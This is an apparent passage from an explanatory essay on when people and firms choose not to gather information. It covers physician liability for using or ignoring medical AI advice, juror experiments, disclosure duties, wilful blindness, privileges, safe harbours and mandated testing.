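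Insurers can reduce the waste by paying the fee only when the doctor follows the advice, and leaving the patient to pay otherwise. The doctor in the first example then consults the system only between 31% and 92%. This removes the pointless consultations for patients below 8%, but the doctor still doesn't consult the system between 25% and 31%, because the fee was never the reason for not asking there.

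Asking can also hurt a doctor's reputation among colleagues. Singh summarises a 2020 model, developed with Dai, in which highly skilled doctors skip useful tests so that their peers can tell them apart from weaker doctors who need the tests. In that model, a greater threat of malpractice suits can make the skipping worse. There is some evidence that doctors are right to worry about their peers' opinion. Medical Economics (2025) reported a randomised experiment in which 276 clinicians read a short description of a doctor managing a patient's diabetes. They rated the doctor as less competent if AI was the main tool for the decision, and the effect was weaker if the doctor used AI only to check a decision.

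### What jurors hold against a doctor

Dai and Singh assume that a harmed patient is more likely to sue a doctor who went against the system's advice. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues tested whether ordinary people also blame such a doctor more. In their experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 people acted as jurors in a hypothetical case against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. The participants were US residents aged 18 to 89 whose main language was English, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

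When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0% when the system had missed it too. For a missed cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. The radiologist made the same mistake in each pair of cases, and only the record of what the system found differed.

These figures also bear on Dai and Singh's point about accuracy. A radiologist who has missed a bleed faces a 72.9% chance of blame if the system caught it and 50.0% if it didn't. The average chance of blame is therefore 64% with a system that catches 60% of such bleeds and 72% with one that catches 95%. Each mistake that remains is harder to defend with the better system, but radiologists aren't necessarily worse off overall, because that system should also prevent many mistakes. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for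 radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing what AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

An earlier experiment was more reassuring. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four stories in which a doctor consulted an AI system and the patient was then harmed. The system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, doctors who accepted advice to give standard care had a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it. But doctors who rejected nonstandard advice and gave standard care got no similar protection.

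The second result doesn't fit the prevailing rule in Dai and Singh's table, which protects a doctor who gives standard care whatever the system recommended. Jurors seem to take the system's advice seriously even when it departs from normal practice, so their judgments fall between the two rules.

In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer argued against the common view that malpractice law undermines the use of AI tools. But the doctor had already consulted the system in all four stories, so they can't show whether asking is safer than not asking. They show only that a doctor who has asked does better to follow standard advice. That is compatible with the older legal argument, reported in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, that the safest way to use medical AI is to confirm decisions already made.

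Bernstein and colleagues then looked for ways to lower the blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, they gave 282 people a case in which a 50-year-old came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI system correctly flagged a bleed on the brain scan, but the radiologist saw none. The patient therefore got a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous during a bleed, and suffered permanent brain damage. Some participants learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others learned that the radiologist had read it twice, first without the result and then with it.

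In the single-reading group, 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the double-reading group. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the second group's radiologist both took a second look and formed an opinion before seeing the AI result, and the experiment doesn't show how much each of these mattered. If jurors reward the extra care, a radiologist could get the same benefit by reading twice after seeing the result.

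The second reading takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for using AI, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The second reading also changed only how people judged the mistake, since the patient in the story suffered the same harm either way.

These percentages are not reliable forecasts of verdicts, because participants read a short story and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, take instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the percentages themselves, since every group faced the same simplifications. Attitudes may also change. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Bernstein says that perceptions of AI and of human liability are changing quickly along with the technology.

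### When a duty to disclose stops people testing

Requiring people to disclose test results, so that they can't hide bad ones, can discourage them from testing at all. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed this in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). In their model, a seller can test a product for free, and buyers can't see whether the seller did. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers read silence as bad news, so the seller tests and publishes the result. If the law requires sellers to disclose any result they have, a silent seller must not have tested. Buyers can then believe a seller who claims not to know the product's quality, so a seller who would rather not know has no reason to test.

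The harmful activity shows the same thing in numbers. At p = 0.2, testing in secret promised the decision-maker 0.584, compared with 0.52 for not testing, so it tested and ended up with 0.40 once the outside party expected this. Now add a law that fines anyone caught hiding a result. Only a decision-maker with a bad result would hide it, which happens one time in five, so an expected fine of F lowers the payoff from secret testing to

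0.584 − 0.2F

The payoff from secret testing is below 0.52 once the fine F is more than 0.32. Such a fine is small compared with the penalty of 2 for proven harm, but it makes secret testing pointless. The outside party can then safely take silence to mean that the decision-maker doesn't know, and the decision-maker keeps its 0.52. The activity continues in the one case in five where it is harmful. The duty to disclose makes the decision-maker better off and leaves everyone else knowing less.

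Steven Shavell reached a more favourable view of the same duty in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), because he also counted the cost of getting the information. Suppose half of all houses have a hidden fault. A sound house is worth 200 and a faulty one 100, but an owner who knows about the fault can spend 70 on a repair that makes the house worth 200. Without an inspection, a house sells for the average of 150. With one, it yields 200 if sound, or 130 after the cost of the repair if faulty, for an average of 165. So an inspection is worthwhile only if it costs less than 15.

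Suppose an inspection costs 20. If owners can keep bad results to themselves, an owner who inspects in secret gets 200 for a sound house and still gets 150 for a faulty one by saying nothing. That averages 175, so the inspection seems to be worth 25. Every owner therefore inspects, buyers start to distrust any house without a report, and owners end up with an average of 165 − 20, or 145, when they would have had 150 if nobody had inspected. If owners have to disclose what they find, the inspection is worth only 15 to them, so they rightly skip it at a cost of 20 but would rightly pay for it at a cost of 10.

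So a duty to disclose discourages testing in both models, but in Shavell's example it discourages only tests that aren't worth their cost. The difference comes from the shape of the penalty. The price of a house falls in a straight line as buyers come to think a fault more likely, until it reaches 130, where the house would be worth repairing anyway, so a seller loses no more on average by letting buyers learn the truth. The decision-maker with the harmful activity faces a convex penalty. Revealing the truth raises that penalty by 0.32 on average compared with silence, while a better decision gains only 0.20.

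Shavell concludes that buyers, by contrast, have too little reason to look for socially useful information if they must disclose it. A geologist who suspects oil under a farm gains nothing from looking if the farmer must be told the result before any offer is made.

### Choosing ignorance in court

A court can treat deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a driver brought a car across the Mexican border knowing that its boot had a suspicious empty space, but he had not looked inside it. The space held about 110 pounds of marijuana, and the appeals court upheld his conviction for knowingly carrying the drug.

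The Supreme Court set out the modern test for *wilful blindness* in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong maker of deep fryers had copied a rival's design. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying, and the lawyer found no problem. The court held that someone is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. The company met both conditions.

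Many people don't meet the first condition. When the probability of harm is p = 0.2, the decision-maker thinks the activity is probably safe, and it would be hard to call a 20% chance a high probability. If p were above 1/2, the decision-maker would stop without being told to. So in this example the doctrine doesn't apply to the people who gain most from not testing, though it would apply to someone who was nearly sure of harm and carried on for some other reason.

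Negligence law judges people less by what they believed than by what a careful person would have found out. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, which would have picked up the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand found the owners liable anyway, writing of some precautions that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A doctor who skips a test that any careful doctor would order is in the same position. Ignorance protects the doctor only where the test is optional, as the use of many AI systems still is.

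Patent law gives companies an unusually clear reason not to read other people's patents. An American court can award up to three times the normal damages for wilful infringement, and since *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016) wilfulness has depended on what the infringer knew at the time. Law professor Mark Lemley wrote in *Ignoring Patents* (2008) that lawyers routinely advise technology companies not to read patents if they can avoid it.

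Advice not to read patents can be sound even for an honest company. Suppose a product has a small chance of infringing somebody's patent, and a court would triple the damages if the engineers had read it. If reading the patent leads them to change the design in a fraction d of the cases where it would infringe, the expected damages are 3(1 − d) times what they would be if they hadn't read it. Reading therefore lowers the expected damages only if d is more than two-thirds. Engineers may well fall short of that, because they are not lawyers, patents are hard to read, and many products touch on thousands of them. But inventors get patents in exchange for publishing how their inventions work, and engineers who mustn't read patents can't learn from them.

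Congress removed part of the problem in 2011 by barring courts from treating a company's failure to get legal advice about a patent as evidence of wilful infringement. But ignoring patents has carried its own risk since *Global-Tech*. In 2019 a federal court in Texas allowed a case against the phone maker HTC to go ahead, partly because the plaintiff alleged that the company had a policy of not reviewing other people's patents. Other courts have been less willing to treat such a policy as wilful blindness.

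Courts can infer that a missing record was unfavourable to the party that should have kept it, but federal rules have limited this since 2015. If electronic records are lost, a judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. The rule covers records that existed and that the party had a duty to preserve, usually because it could see a lawsuit coming. It doesn't apply to records that a company never created, so never creating an awkward record is safer than deleting one.

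### Research that a company would rather not have

Companies can face this choice when deciding whether to do research. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal studies of how Instagram affected teenagers, and lawmakers and plaintiffs have quoted them ever since. Rivals that had never studied the question had no internal findings that could be used against them in this way.

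In September 2025, four current and former employees of Meta, formerly Facebook, gave Congress documents about the company's research on children in virtual reality. They said company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked such research after Haugen's leak. Meta replied that the employees had stitched a few examples together to fit a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

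A month later, Bloomberg Law reported on a ruling in the District of Columbia's lawsuit over harm to teenagers. Judge Yvonne Williams found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove, block or limit findings in order to reduce the company's liability, and held that attorney–client privilege did not protect those communications. Meta called them routine discussions between lawyers and clients and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

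The ruling is better evidence than the employees' account because a judge had read the disputed documents. But it concerns advice about particular studies and doesn't show how much research the company would otherwise have done. Meta's count of approved studies doesn't show that either, since a company could approve many studies and still avoid the few questions whose answers would hurt it most.

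### Letting people look in private

If people avoid information because a court might see it, one remedy is to keep it out of court. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals can report errors to outside safety organisations, and patients who sue generally can't get the reports. Patients can still get their own medical records. Many states also protect doctors' reviews of one another's work, and some protect companies' audits of their own pollution.

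A *privilege* of this kind turns open use into private use, which in the dosing example was better for the doctor than not collecting. It works best when nobody can deduce the information from the decision-maker's next action. A hospital that learns from a report and retrains its staff reveals little. A privilege works less well for the harmful activity, because stopping the activity reveals the result. If the outside party draws no conclusion from silence, a decision-maker that learns of the harm in private loses 1.08 by carrying on and 2 by stopping. With a privilege alone, it would therefore run the test but continue the harmful activity.

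Privilege also harms people, since without the protected documents, someone injured by a known fault may be unable to prove that the company knew. Companies can extend privilege to ordinary work by routing it through their lawyers, which is one reason judges check whether a claim of privilege is justified, as Williams did.

A *safe harbour* lowers the penalty for people who look for problems, report what they find and fix it. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of its fines for companies that discover a violation through regular audits, disclose it within 21 days and correct it promptly. It still takes back any money they saved by breaking the rules. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If the mistake was inadvertent and they report it within ten days, the aviation regulator usually won't fine them or suspend their licence.

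The harmful activity shows how far a safe harbour has to cut the penalty. Suppose the decision-maker must disclose any result it has, and let P be its penalty if it finds harm, reports it and stops. Testing then gives 0.8 − 0.2P on average, compared with 0.52 for not testing, so testing is better if P is below 1.4. A cut of just over 30% from the original penalty of 2 is enough. If the decision-maker could hide a bad result, P would have to fall below 1.08 for it to prefer stopping to carrying on in silence. A duty to disclose and a safe harbour therefore work better together than either does alone, because the duty stops people from hiding what they find and the safe harbour gives them a reason to look.

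A regulator can waive a fine, but it can't waive the penalty from public opinion, because customers who read about the violation may still leave. Safe harbours should therefore help a small firm that is worried about fines more than a famous one concerned with bad publicity.

### Requiring the test

The most direct remedy is to make testing compulsory. Drug companies can't sell a new medicine in the United States without running trials, even if they would rather not know the results. In the harmful-activity example, a compulsory perfect test lowers the decision-maker's payoff to 0.40 but stops the activity whenever it is harmful.

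The requirement also has to cover the quality of the test. If the law only makes the decision-maker run some test and publish the result, it can pick one that is right 60% of the time. At p = 0.2, a bad result from that test raises the belief in harm to just 27%, and a good one lowers it to 14%. Neither is enough to make the decision-maker stop, so the activity never ends and its payoff falls only from 0.52 to about 0.51. The test would have to be right at least 80% of the time to ever change the decision. A law can also require testing that isn't worth the price. In Shavell's example, making every owner pay 20 for an inspection worth 15 would waste money on every house.

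In 2024, American health regulators finalised a rule that puts a duty of this kind on users of clinical algorithms. Hospitals and doctors must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools discriminate between groups of patients, and to reduce the harm if they do. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability*, examine how the threat of liability affects the use of such tools. In their model, a firm decides how accurate to make an algorithm for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, and accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. A doctor who follows a less accurate recommendation for a disadvantaged patient is liable if it is wrong.

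At first, greater liability makes the doctor consult the algorithm less for disadvantaged patients. As liability rises further, the firm has more reason to improve the algorithm for them, and the doctor consults it more. With one set of numbers from the paper, the share of disadvantaged patients for whom the doctor consults the algorithm falls from 37.9% with no liability to 37.8%, then rises to 38.7%. At that point the firm switches to an algorithm that is equally accurate for both groups, and the share rises to 57%. The initial fall is tiny in this case, so the paper's main warning may matter little in practice.

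In the same example, the switch also makes the algorithm less accurate for advantaged patients, and the doctor consults it for 57% of them instead of 82%. More use is not always good, because the doctor earns a fee each time and patients bear a cost. Luan and colleagues show that, for some costs and fees, a law requiring equal accuracy leaves both groups worse off.

### Telling the court how often the system is wrong

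None of these remedies changes how the outside party interprets a disagreement, but Bernstein and colleagues also tested one that could. They told some jurors in the brain bleed case the system's *false discovery rate*, the share of its flags that turn out to be wrong. This cut the proportion who held the radiologist liable from 72.9% to 48.8%, about the same proportion as when the system had also missed the bleed.

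This remedy needs no secrecy, and it corrects a mistake that jurors could make. The blood test for the rare disease in the doctor's first example is right 99% of the time, yet 999 of every 1,098 positive results come from healthy people, a false discovery rate of 91%. A juror who hears only that the test is 99% accurate will think that a doctor who doubted a positive result was reckless. The false discovery rate shows that most doctors who doubted one were right.

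The false discovery rate depends on which patients the system examines, so lawyers will argue about which rate to use. If one patient in ten had the disease instead of one in a thousand, the same test's false discovery rate would be about 8%. A radiologist sued over a patient with severe symptoms would cite the rate for everyone who had a scan, and the patient's lawyer would cite the rate for people with those symptoms. The rate for people with those symptoms is closer to what the radiologist should have believed at the time, and a court that used the rate for everyone would excuse too much.
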